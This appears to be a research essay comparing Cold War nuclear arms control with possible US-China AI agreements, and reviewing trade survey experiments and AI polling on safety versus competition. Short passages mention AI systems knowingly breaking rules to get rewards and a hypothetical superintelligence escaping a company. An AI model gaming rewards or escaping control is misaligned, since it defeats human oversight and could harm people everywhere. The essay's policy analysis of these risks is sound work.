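Most large cuts in nuclear weapons came only after the rivalry faded. The American stockpile stood at 22,217 warheads when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and at 3,748 in September 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, is only a partial exception, because Mikhail Gorbachev was already trying to end the Cold War by then. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that countries had built some 125,000 warheads since 1945, about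 97 per cent of them in the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, 2026).

### Why governments kept the bomb

Neorealists assume that states put survival ahead of their position relative to other states. If so, one might have expected two governments that could destroy each other to get rid of their nuclear weapons. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, Rendall (2026) tries to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading people that something threatens all of humanity and justifies extraordinary measures.

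Rendall argues that the world recognised the danger too late. In his summary of the article, he writes that leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, or even a world government, soon after the invention of the bomb. But Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people understood the danger, governments had organised their defence around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know enough about it to agree that they should.

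Many people also think that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but that a war would be much worse if deterrence failed. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, it is about 4 per cent over a president's four-year term, but 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over three centuries. Every government can reasonably hope that war won't happen while it is in office, so each keeps the weapons and leaves the risk to the next. Rendall finds the same attitude in surveys. Many Americans and Russians believed that a nuclear war might well kill them, but most didn't name it as one of their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seemed distant and they could do nothing about it.

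Rendall concludes that deterrence will fail sooner or later. That is right if the yearly risk stays the same, but not if it keeps falling. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the chance that a nuclear war ever happens is only about 18 per cent. Arms control is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the yearly risk, even if the number of warheads stays the same or grows. The hotline, for example, may have made war less likely without removing any warheads.

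The Montreal Review's *Nuclear Counterintuition Risk Reduction During the Cold War* calls Cold War agreements acts of "self-interested self-restraint" between governments that still disagreed about much else. It argues that the agreements also marked nuclear weapons as expensive, unusable and undesirable, at least for countries that wanted to take part in the world economy. The Quincy Institute argues that nuclear cooperation is still in the interest of the United States, Russia and China, although much of it has collapsed in recent years.

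The strongest evidence for this view is that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The NPT doesn't fully explain this, because some countries stayed out of it and others had American protection and less need for a bomb. Nobody can say how likely nuclear war would have been without the agreements. Still, Rendall and the supporters of arms control could both be right, because the agreements may have made war less likely in any given year and also made it easier for governments to tolerate nuclear weapons.

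### What carries over to AI

Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the studies that Hatz reviews, draw the lesson that an AI agreement that preserved one country's lead could look to its rival much as the Baruch Plan looked to Stalin. The chance to agree on anything ambitious may also be brief. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the years 1944 to 1951 and find that radical plans for international control can win broad support. That support faded as the Cold War began and as secrecy and domestic politics got in the way. If a frightening event makes an AI agreement possible, it would help to have terms ready that the country that was behind in AI could accept.

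The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that the United States and China might find it easier to keep other countries from building superintelligence than to limit themselves. Many of those countries would resent a deal that exempted the two leaders, as many resented the treaty for letting five countries keep nuclear weapons. Such a deal also wouldn't limit the competition between the United States and China.

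The smaller Cold War measures are easier to copy. Xiao cites the hotlines as a model for modest steps on AI that the two countries could take now. Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. They think governments would have similar reasons to share solutions to the alignment problem.

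A lock on a Soviet warhead made an unauthorised launch less likely without making the warhead more destructive. Alignment methods, as described earlier, often make AI systems more capable as well as safer. According to a study by Jeffrey Ding that Hatz reviews, even in nuclear safety, more complex technologies required closer cooperation and more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

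### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear war normally requires a government to decide to use the weapons, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that using them will always come down to political decisions. The threat of retaliation can influence such decisions. Loss of control over AI could instead result from an accident in one country. Threats might deter a government from racing to develop AI, but they can't prevent mistakes that its engineers don't know they are making.

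The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* reviews the work of the historian David Holloway, who stresses the danger that war could break out even if neither government wanted it. A false alarm, for instance, could have led to a launch. But in most such scenarios somebody still had to believe the alarm and fire. An accident with a single warhead in Nebraska would have been terrible for people nearby but would not have destroyed the Soviet Union. A superintelligence that escaped from a company in California, by contrast, might harm China as much as the United States.

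The superpowers could build tens of thousands of warheads and survive, provided that nobody fired them, so even agreements that let both arsenals grow could make them somewhat safer. If building or running a sufficiently powerful AI is itself dangerous, an agreement that lets both countries keep building may do little good. An AI version of SALT I might cap chips while algorithms improved, just as SALT I capped launchers while warheads multiplied. The two countries might have to stop together to remove the danger, and the superpowers never managed anything that demanding during the Cold War.

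People had also seen what nuclear weapons could do. By 1946 two cities were in ruins, and later tests showed that hydrogen bombs were far more powerful. Nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Rendall and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to get a reward, but these incidents were much smaller, and people can disagree about what they imply for superintelligence. According to several studies in Hatz's review, there is less agreement about the dangers of AI than there was about the dangers of the bomb after Hiroshima.

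The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that visible destruction may not be enough to overcome rivalry. The Cuban missile crisis had more effect, perhaps because both leaders lived through it and could see how close they had come to nuclear war. AI might produce a similar near miss, such as a system that escaped and did serious damage before people stopped it. But people may not be able to stop the first serious escape.

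Because AI is hard to count, limits on it would be harder to check than limits on missiles. From the 1960s, American and Soviet satellites could photograph missile silos, so neither country had to let inspectors in to check the SALT I limits. Satellites cannot show how capable an AI system is. In another study that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker suggests that verification might still be manageable if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods early.

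AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison raises unrealistic hopes and distracts from practical rules for each sector. The objection is fair for most uses of AI, since a hospital's diagnostic software has little in common with a warhead. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because rules for hospitals or banks wouldn't stop two governments from racing to build it.

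## Do people want their country to gain more than China, even at a cost?

Survey experiments test how much people mind a rival's gains more directly than treaties, which show only what governments accepted. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, describe the same policy to each group with one detail changed, and compare the answers. Large groups formed this way seldom differ much by chance, so a big difference in their answers usually comes from the changed detail. The main experiments on relative gains are about trade.

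### A larger gain for China

Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, surveyed 1,733 Americans in August 2018, about four months after the US-China trade war began. Some of them read that the United States was proposing to remove limits on Chinese imports, and that this would make both Americans and Chinese people better off. Half of these respondents also read that the Chinese would gain significantly more. Reading this lowered average support for the plan by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour). When the partner was an unnamed country, it lowered support by 0.29 points.

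Anyone who turned against the plan for this reason was willing to give up a gain for Americans because foreigners would gain more, as Grieco's formula predicts when k is high enough. The evidence for this is strong for China but weaker for the unnamed country. If the extra information had no effect, chance would still produce a difference as large as the 0.29 for the unnamed country about 8 per cent of the time, and one as large as the 0.71 for China less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The evidence that people treat China differently is also weaker than it looks. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that even if the true effects were equal, the two reductions would differ by this much about one time in ten.

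The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so they were not a random sample of Americans. The main results did not change when Yeung and Quek reweighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, education and party.

Two older experiments also suggest that the partner's identity matters. Rousseau asked students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to Russia, China, Japan or Canada. People were more willing to accept it with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. In *How Americans Think About Trade* (2001), Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro varied who gained more, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Support for restricting trade was highest when a rich enemy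 gained more than the United States. Powell's model would predict this, because a rich enemy has both the motive and the means to turn its gains into weapons.

### A loss for the partner

The rest of Yeung and Quek's respondents read about a plan to limit imports, which would help Americans but hurt people in the other country. Some of them also read that the foreign losses would be significantly greater than the American gains.

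Grieco's formula predicts that larger foreign losses should make the plan more popular. Suppose the United States gains 5 and China loses 5. With k at 1, the plan is worth 5 + 10 = 15 to the United States. If China loses 20 instead, it is worth 5 + 25 = 30. But when people learned that the foreign losses were larger, support fell by 0.57 points when the other country was China and by 0.80 when it was unnamed.

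The respondents' written explanations suggest why. When the partner was China, the share who mentioned concern for other people rose by 16 percentage points, and the share who gave selfish or national reasons fell by the same amount. Most of those who expressed concern did not want to make foreigners suffer, and some mentioned equality. People may give kinder reasons in a survey than the ones they act on, but respondents could have done that without also lowering their support. Few worried about retaliation, and cautious people were no more likely than others to turn against the plan. Some people may simply have disliked a policy that left the world as a whole poorer, and that explanation is harder to rule out.

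The formula uses the same value of k whether a country is ahead or behind. These answers fit better with a weight that changes sign, so that people dislike their country falling behind but also dislike it getting far ahead by hurting others.

### News of national decline

Grieco expected k to be higher in a country whose power is declining. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022), in *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, tested a similar idea in surveys of 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese people in the winter of 2020–21. Respondents read that their government was considering a trade agreement with another country. Some then saw a graph forecasting that the other country's economy would overtake theirs by 2030, others saw one with their own country pulling further ahead, and a comparison group saw no forecast. In the United States, one version of the decline forecast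 named China as the other country, and in China, one version of the rising-power forecast named the United States.

News of decline made people less willing to sign, but news of rising power did not make them noticeably more willing. Respondents rated their support from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The American average was 0.7 without a forecast, 0.4 after news of decline and 0.1 when the rival was China. Nguyen and colleagues report the reductions as percentages, which are easy to misread. The fall from 0.7 to 0.1 is 86 per cent, but this does not mean that 86 per cent of supporters changed their minds. The percentage depends on how the scale is numbered. If the same answers ran from 1 to 5, the average would fall from 3.7 to 3.1, or 16 per cent.

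| Respondents | Forecast | Reported fall in average support | The same fall on a scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | An unnamed country overtakes the United States | 43% | 8% |
| American | China overtakes the United States | 86% | 16% |
| Chinese | An unnamed country overtakes China | 18% | 4% |
| Chinese | China pulls ahead of the United States | 28% | 6% |

The last row is surprising, because these respondents had good news about their own country and still became less willing to sign. The most likely reason is that they disliked a deal with the United States during a trade war. The American figure of 86 per cent probably reflects a similar dislike of China as well as fear of decline. Every group of Americans that considered a deal with China also saw the forecast, so the experiment can't separate the two reactions.

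The 43 and 18 per cent figures are therefore better evidence about relative power. Even when the graph did not name the main rival, 18 per cent of the Americans said they had thought of China and 13 per cent of the Chinese said they had thought of the United States, but leaving these people out hardly changed the results. A bigger weakness is that the averages exclude everyone who answered "don't know", 27 per cent of the American sample and 8 per cent of the Chinese one.

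People who saw a forecast of their country's decline expected it to lose from the international order over the next ten years. In a statistical analysis, this expectation accounted for nearly all of the difference in willingness to trade between Americans shown decline and those shown rising power, and for about 63 per cent of the difference in China. This suggests that respondents worried about what a stronger rival could do later. The results show that willingness to trade depends on relative power, but they do not show how people would judge a particular division of gains, because the forecasts described the two economies and not who would gain more from the agreement.

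### Trade as a contest

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these findings. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) surveyed 2,350 Americans in 2013, and 1,570 of them read about a policy that would create American jobs. In one version the trading partner also gained jobs, and in another it lost them. If people wanted a relative advantage, they should have supported the second version more, but average support on a four-point scale was 2.74 when both countries gained and 2.78 when the partner lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

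The averages combine two groups with opposite preferences. About half of the respondents had said months earlier that trade creates jobs in other countries and destroys them in the United States, and they preferred the version in which the partner lost jobs. So did people who scored high on "social dominance orientation", a measure of how much someone approves of some groups ranking above others. The remaining respondents tended to prefer the version in which everyone gained. Seeing trade as a contest was almost unrelated to approving of hierarchy. People who saw trade as a contest were more often older, educated and well paid, while poorly educated men were more likely to approve of hierarchy.

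Yeung and Quek offer another reason for the small average difference. Taking jobs from foreigners gives the United States a relative gain but also harms people, and the two effects may cancel out. Their own test avoided this problem because both countries gained in both versions. The experiments also measured different things, and people may react more strongly to job losses than to a vague statement about welfare.

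The preference for the partner to lose is also hard to interpret. The policy created the same number of American jobs in both versions, but respondents believed that the United States gained more when the other country lost. Some may have favored the partner's loss because they wrongly thought it would bring Americans more.

Responses also differ by party. In Mutz and Kim's experiment, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats when the partner lost jobs, and Democrats were more supportive when both countries gained. Nguyen and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats reacted about equally to news of decline relative to an unnamed country. When the rival was China, Republican support fell by 0.9 points on the five-point scale, significantly more than Democratic support. Independents reacted much as Republicans did. Party seems to affect how people see China more than whether they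 mind falling behind.

Mutz and Lee (2020), in *How Much is One American Worth?*, compared the same American data with a survey of 2,000 Canadians. Unlike Americans, Canadians on average preferred the policy that benefited both countries. About 50 per cent of Americans saw trade as a contest that their country was losing, compared with 27 per cent of Canadians. For Canadians, about ten new jobs abroad made up for the loss of one at home, whereas even a thousand were not enough for Americans.

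This is compatible with Yeung and Quek's finding that Americans care about harm to foreigners, because people can rank an American job above a thousand foreign ones and still prefer to do less damage. According to Political Science Now's *In New APSR Article Political Scientists Ask How Much Is One American Worth*, American support for taking jobs from a partner rose when the United States gained more jobs for each one that foreigners lost.

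### Envy, fairness and fear

Three people might reject a deal because China would gain more. One might resent China's success, another might think both countries should gain equally, and a third might worry that China will spend its gains on missiles. They would give the same answer about this deal but disagree about others.

| Motive | China gains more than the United States | A friendly country gains more | China loses far more than the United States gains |
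|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | Objects | Objects | Approves |
| Fairness | Objects | Objects | Objects |
| Fear for security | Objects | Accepts | Approves, unless China might retaliate |

Mutz and Kim illustrate envy with an Eastern European folk tale. God offers to grant a peasant called Vladimir any wish, but will give his neighbour Ivan twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. A milder version appears in a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues, which Mutz and Lee describe. Participants typically accepted less for their own group so that it would get more than another group, rather than giving both groups the same, largest possible benefit. The groups were artificial and could hardly threaten each other, so fear for security can't explain the choice.

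Fear explains other results better. Rousseau's respondents were more willing to let Canada gain than to let China gain, and news of a rival overtaking the United States reduced support for trade even when the rival wasn't named. But Rousseau's respondents also preferred Russia to Japan, an American ally. They may have worried that Japan would overtake the United States economically, since its economy was then much larger than Russia's.

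Support fell when foreigners would suffer larger losses, which fits best with a concern for fairness or compassion. But people disagree about what is fair. When Mutz and Lee asked respondents what they had been thinking, some wrote that Americans deserved the jobs because they were Americans, and others wrote that people in poor countries deserved them because their need was greater.

All three motives are probably at work in different people, and often in the same person. The mixture matters to a negotiator. People who want fairness might accept an AI agreement with China if it divided the benefits more equally. People who fear China would want to know what it could do with its share, and an equal split might not reassure them. People who envy China would consider it a drawback if the agreement made China safer.

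### How much would Americans give up?

None of these experiments can provide a value for k, because participants who were told that a partner would gain "significantly" more were not told how much more. Participants also did not lose any money because of their answers.

In a July 2025 poll reported in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025), 34 per cent of Americans wanted to reduce trade with China significantly even if it raised consumer prices, down from 57 per cent in 2021. Support was still 57 per cent among Republicans but had fallen to 17 per cent among Democrats. Some supporters may have wanted to protect American jobs or supply chains, so the poll doesn't show how many people would accept higher prices just to hold China back.

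On relations with China more broadly, 53 per cent of the 2,148 adults in the same poll preferred friendly cooperation and engagement, up from 40 per cent a year earlier, while 44 per cent preferred working actively to limit the growth of China's power. Two-thirds of Democrats chose cooperation, compared with a third of Republicans, the widest gap since the question was first asked in 2006.

The balance of power hardly changed in that year, so it can't explain a rise of 13 percentage points. The Chicago Council suggests that Democrats may have disliked President Trump's version of competition, that they worried more about problems at home, and that higher tariffs turned people against a trade war. If so, much of the apparent public judgement about China is a judgement about the president or the price of goods, and it could change again with the next president.

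Support for cooperation also has limits. In the same survey, 68 per cent wanted to stop American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, and 82 per cent opposed letting any one country dominate Asia. Asked about goals for relations with China, 62 per cent said avoiding a military conflict was very important, and 58 per cent said the same about keeping the American lead in technology. Republicans put the technological lead first, while Democrats put avoiding conflict first. Respondents could call both goals very important, so most of them did not have to choose between them.

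### Politicians, officials and economists

In a 1990 *Wall Street Journal* article titled "Do We Want US to Be Rich or Japan Poor?", Robert Reich, a Harvard scholar who later became US labour secretary, asked whether Americans would accept slower growth to keep Japan from growing much faster. Mutz and Lee cited Reich in a draft of their article to support the claim that Republicans will generally sacrifice absolute gains to stop trading partners from gaining more.

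Reich's informal question about Japan is a weak basis for a claim about Republicans two decades later. Mutz and Lee's own experiment doesn't establish the claim either. The policy created as many American jobs when the partner gained as when it lost, so Republicans could prefer the partner to lose without giving up any American jobs.

American politicians of both parties talk as though relative gains matter. Yeung and Quek quote Bernie Sanders's warning that it was wrong to pretend China was not a major economic competitor, and Joe Biden's 2020 promise of a plan to use tariffs "to win". But politicians have an incentive to repeat what voters want to hear, so such statements are poor evidence of what they would choose in private. Better evidence comes from 1989, when the United States reopened the FSX fighter agreement with Japan and officials risked a quarrel with an ally to limit Japan's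 gains.

Mutz and Kim compare economists to neoliberal institutionalists because economists seem to ask mostly whether trade makes a country richer, while much of the public thinks more like a realist and asks which country is gaining more. Training may therefore change how people answer this question. Defence officials, who spend their careers studying what rivals could do with their gains, might give those gains more weight than the public does.

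Even so, public opinion can limit what leaders do. American politicians have to win elections in places that lost jobs to Chinese imports. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the Chinese government also consulted the public on how to respond in the trade war, apparently to avoid widespread discontent. A government that wanted an AI agreement would have to defend it at home, which would be harder if opponents could show that the other country was getting more.

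### From trade to catastrophe

A trade deal divides benefits, and refusing one usually leaves both countries roughly where they were. Mutz and Kim tested gains for both countries, for the United States alone and for the partner alone, but not a loss for both. None of the trade experiments tested whether people would risk a disaster for everyone in order to stay ahead. Since k has no effect when both countries lose equally, someone who hates to see China gain might fear such a disaster as much as anyone else.

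An agreement that made both countries safer but helped China more would probably lose some American support, as Yeung and Quek's plan to remove import limits did. The size of that loss is hard to predict, because people may care far more about safety from a catastrophe than about cheaper imports.

The evidence on foreign losses is mildly reassuring. In an earlier example, a state with a high enough k welcomed an AI catastrophe that hurt its rival more than itself. The Americans in Yeung and Quek's survey reacted the opposite way to foreign losses, even during a trade war and when the losses would fall on Chinese people. Few of them seem to have seen a rival's suffering as a benefit.

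Mutz and Lee also varied the number of jobs at stake from one to a thousand, and average support changed by less than one point on the four-point scale. Restraint in an AI race can depend on whether a government considers loss of control three times as bad as defeat or ten times as bad. If people are as insensitive to the size of a disaster as they were to the number of jobs, the public may not push governments to treat extinction as much worse than a serious accident.

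Research on deaths has found a similar pattern. Mutz and Lee describe a 2008 study by Felicia Pratto and Demis Glasford, which found that the number of enemy civilians at risk made little difference to people's choices. Americans valued American and foreign lives equally when the two countries' interests did not conflict, and valued American lives more when they did. People who think of AI as a race may therefore care less about harm to the other country than people who think of it as a common danger.

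## Do people put AI safety ahead of staying ahead of China?

Polls about AI come closer than the trade experiments to asking people to weigh a rival's gain against a danger to both countries. Large majorities of Americans want safety to come before speed, and similar majorities want the United States to lead. Opinion looks more divided when pollsters mention that caution could mean falling behind.

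### How much does leading matter?

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults that June. Forty-three per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) is more emphatic. RAND asked 2,000 people in spring 2025 to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. 37 per cent chose 10, and 72 per cent chose 6 or more. RAND concluded that the public shares the White House's view that America must win.

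These results are more alike than the conclusions suggest. Including those who answered "somewhat important", 77 per cent of Pew's respondents wanted America to lead. About three-quarters of people in both surveys wanted this, but many of them didn't want it very strongly. RAND didn't ask people to choose between leadership and anything else, so we can't learn from its survey what they would give up for it.

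A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, allows a better comparison. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the survey of 2,140 adults in late September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The same people rated both goals on the same scale, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. But respondents could rate both goals highly, and many probably did.

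Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about human control, but 54 per cent of Republicans in Pew's survey considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. The gap between age groups was wider. Among people aged 65 or over, 56 per cent gave these answers, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

Many Americans also think their country has lost its lead in AI. In the Pew survey, 36 per cent said China was more advanced, 12 per cent said the United States was, and 33 per cent weren't sure. Graylin estimated that American models were still slightly ahead. The belief that China leads fits a wider pessimism, since nearly two-thirds of Americans think China is at least as powerful as the United States (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026).

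Answers to a question about giving up the lead may depend on who respondents think is ahead. Someone who thinks China is already ahead may feel there is little to lose by being careful, or may want to hurry and catch up. A pollster who doesn't ask respondents who they think is ahead can't tell how they understood the choice.

### Safety against speed

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans favoured maintaining the rules.

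However, the question is broad. Someone who wants companies to protect medical records but has never worried about superintelligence would also choose the rules. Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted or how much delay they would accept.

By autumn 2026 pollsters were asking about more extreme dangers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, by 86 to 9 per cent. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

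Many people worry more about the misuse of AI than about losing control of it. In the same poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. The larger group could include people worried about criminals, AI companies, their own government or China's. Some of them might therefore think a strong American lead would make them safer.

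Concern about jobs is another reason to want limits on AI. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 per cent of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 62 per cent worried that it could escape control and endanger humanity's future, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (蕃新聞, 2026). An agreement with China that prevented superintelligence but let companies automate office work would do little for a voter who mainly feared unemployment.

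### How can people want both?

Gallup also found that 79 per cent considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 per cent wanted to keep the safety rules, at least 59 per cent must have held both views. (Even if all 21 per cent who didn't give the first answer had wanted the rules, the other 59 per cent who wanted them would still have come from the group that wanted the lead.)

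Wanting AI safety needn't conflict with wanting to stay ahead of China. A person can hope that the United States stays ahead and still accept that it might not. Some policies also serve both aims. If an American company protects its models from theft, they are harder for Chinese competitors to copy and for criminals to misuse.

Respondents to a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters did not have to choose between AI safety and strategic advantage, because separate questions covered them. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 84 per cent agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI. Asked about their priorities for AI policy, 71 per cent chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining America's strategic advantage, while 17 per cent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. At least 55 per cent therefore gave both majority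 answers.

Respondents chose between keeping AI from enemies and giving developers freedom, not between strategic advantage and human control. The more popular answer also combined keeping AI from terrorists with staying ahead of China, so it attracted people who wanted the first but didn't care about the second.

The result on loss of control has a weakness too. The statement that people agreed with began with the claim that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and offered no opposing view. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) used a more balanced description in a questionnaire, explaining that some experts fear AI programs could become uncontrollable and that others consider this fear exaggerated.

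Even so, the 84 per cent figure is probably close to the share of people who want AI kept under control, because about eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC survey considered human control highly important without first reading that there was a serious risk. But it is a poor measure of how many people think a loss of control is likely.

### When the question mentions China

Several pollsters have asked people more directly to choose between safety and competition. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters in which eight in ten favoured a careful approach to AI and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The question mentioned China only as a reason to hurry, without stating that the United States could lose its lead by being careful.

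Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them.

Change Research found a similar pattern in March 2025, when a majority preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. In the same survey, a majority supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters care about both safety and staying ahead of China, but mostly choose safety when they have to pick one.

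*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) covers a September 2026 Politico poll that found less agreement. Although 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

| Poll | What caution meant | What it might cost | Result |
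|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keeping rules for safety and data security | Slower development | 80% for, 9% for speed |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach | Not stated | About 80% for, 20% for speed |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | The lead might pass to China | Majority for |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down | Falling behind | Split |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards | Slower development | 86% for, 9% against |

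Polls by Politico and Quinnipiac in the same month both found widespread fear for human survival. Yet 77 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted American companies to slow down or stop, while Politico's were divided on slowing down, most likely because Politico's question mentioned falling behind. That can't be the whole explanation if Change Research is right that most voters would accept falling behind in exchange for stricter rules. People may find rules easier to accept than a slowdown because they can hope the rules won't slow anything down.

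People who think AI might destroy humanity don't necessarily support restraint. Some of Politico's respondents must have held that view and still objected to falling behind China. They may have thought the danger was small, or expected China to create it anyway if America stopped, as the rival does in Tan's model.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, wrote in discussing an earlier survey that the threat of China leading in AI can soften support for restrictions. A plurality of respondents considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home, but only a minority wanted rapid development.

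Poll results also depend on which alternatives people are offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66 to 21. The ban would have applied only to the United States, and the question left out what China would do in the meantime.

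### When other countries accept limits too

The models of AI competition suggest that people should like restraint more if the rival is restrained as well. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 per cent supported shared safety standards for advanced AI and 26 per cent opposed them. But the same people gave more support to a purely American policy, a formal safety review for advanced models, which 65 per cent favoured and 19 per cent opposed.

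| Group | Support for an American safety review | Support for shared international standards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 65% | 55% | −10 |
| Democrats | 64% | 55% | −9 |
| Republicans | 66% | 49% | −17 |
| Independents | 65% | 60% | −5 |

This doesn't necessarily contradict the models, because the question didn't describe mutual restraint. The arguments in favour referred to coordinating with allies, while those against included a warning that adversaries like China would continue "developing AI without restrictions". Respondents were therefore judging an agreement that China might not join, which would leave the United States relatively worse off. The question also mentioned that foreign governments might influence American companies, so concern about China can't explain the whole drop.

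A University of Maryland survey asked about something closer to a binding treaty, though on a different technology. It found that 74 per cent of Americans wanted their government to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, enforced by an international agency. Before answering, respondents judged arguments for and against. Between 60 and 64 per cent found each argument against convincing, including one that limits on America and its allies could give enemies an advantage. So at least a third must have found that argument convincing and still wanted the treaty.

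They may have expected the agency to catch cheats, or thought the danger of uncontrolled weapons was worse. More people, 74 to 81 per cent, found the arguments for the treaty convincing, including the risk of the weapons getting out of control. This is encouraging for supporters of an AI treaty, but a ban on more powerful AI might require giving up medicines or economic growth, which a ban on a kind of weapon doesn't.

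Some Americans would rather impose limits on AI than negotiate them. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 50 per cent wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23 per cent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The more popular option addressed fears of both unsafe AI and falling behind China, but it would work only if the United States could enforce restrictions on China, which has nuclear weapons.

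In late September 2026, presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Pollsters seem to have paid this agreement little attention so far. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports that in November, 28 per cent of Americans considered China an enemy, 32 per cent unfriendly, and 21 per cent friendly or an ally.

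Americans can dislike China and still support deals with it. American Compass, a conservative think tank, commissioned a YouGov poll before a summit in Beijing in May 2026. By 66 to 12 per cent, Americans wanted Trump to seek closer economic cooperation rather than take a hard line that would further separate the two economies. Even respondents it classed as China hawks preferred cooperation, by 55 to 24 per cent. But Americans rejected selling China the most advanced chips. They might similarly support an AI agreement that reduced the danger from AI but oppose one that required the United States to share technology.

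### Who paid for the polls?

A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and decides which results to publicise. The AI Policy Institute advocates a more cautious path for AI, according to TIME. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) emphasises that mandatory standards beat every alternative in the institute's survey. The report also includes the full wording of the questions, which shows that some were leading.

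Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had nearly the opposite interest. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, founded the think tank to keep the United States competitive in AI and other technologies. Its poll still found a large majority for safety rules. When organisations with different aims get similar answers, bias by either one is a less likely explanation.

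The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, has a more commercial interest, since AI threatens many artists' jobs. A poll it commissioned found that AI guardrails were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The poll compared the popularity of two ideas, so it doesn't show that people would give up one for the other.

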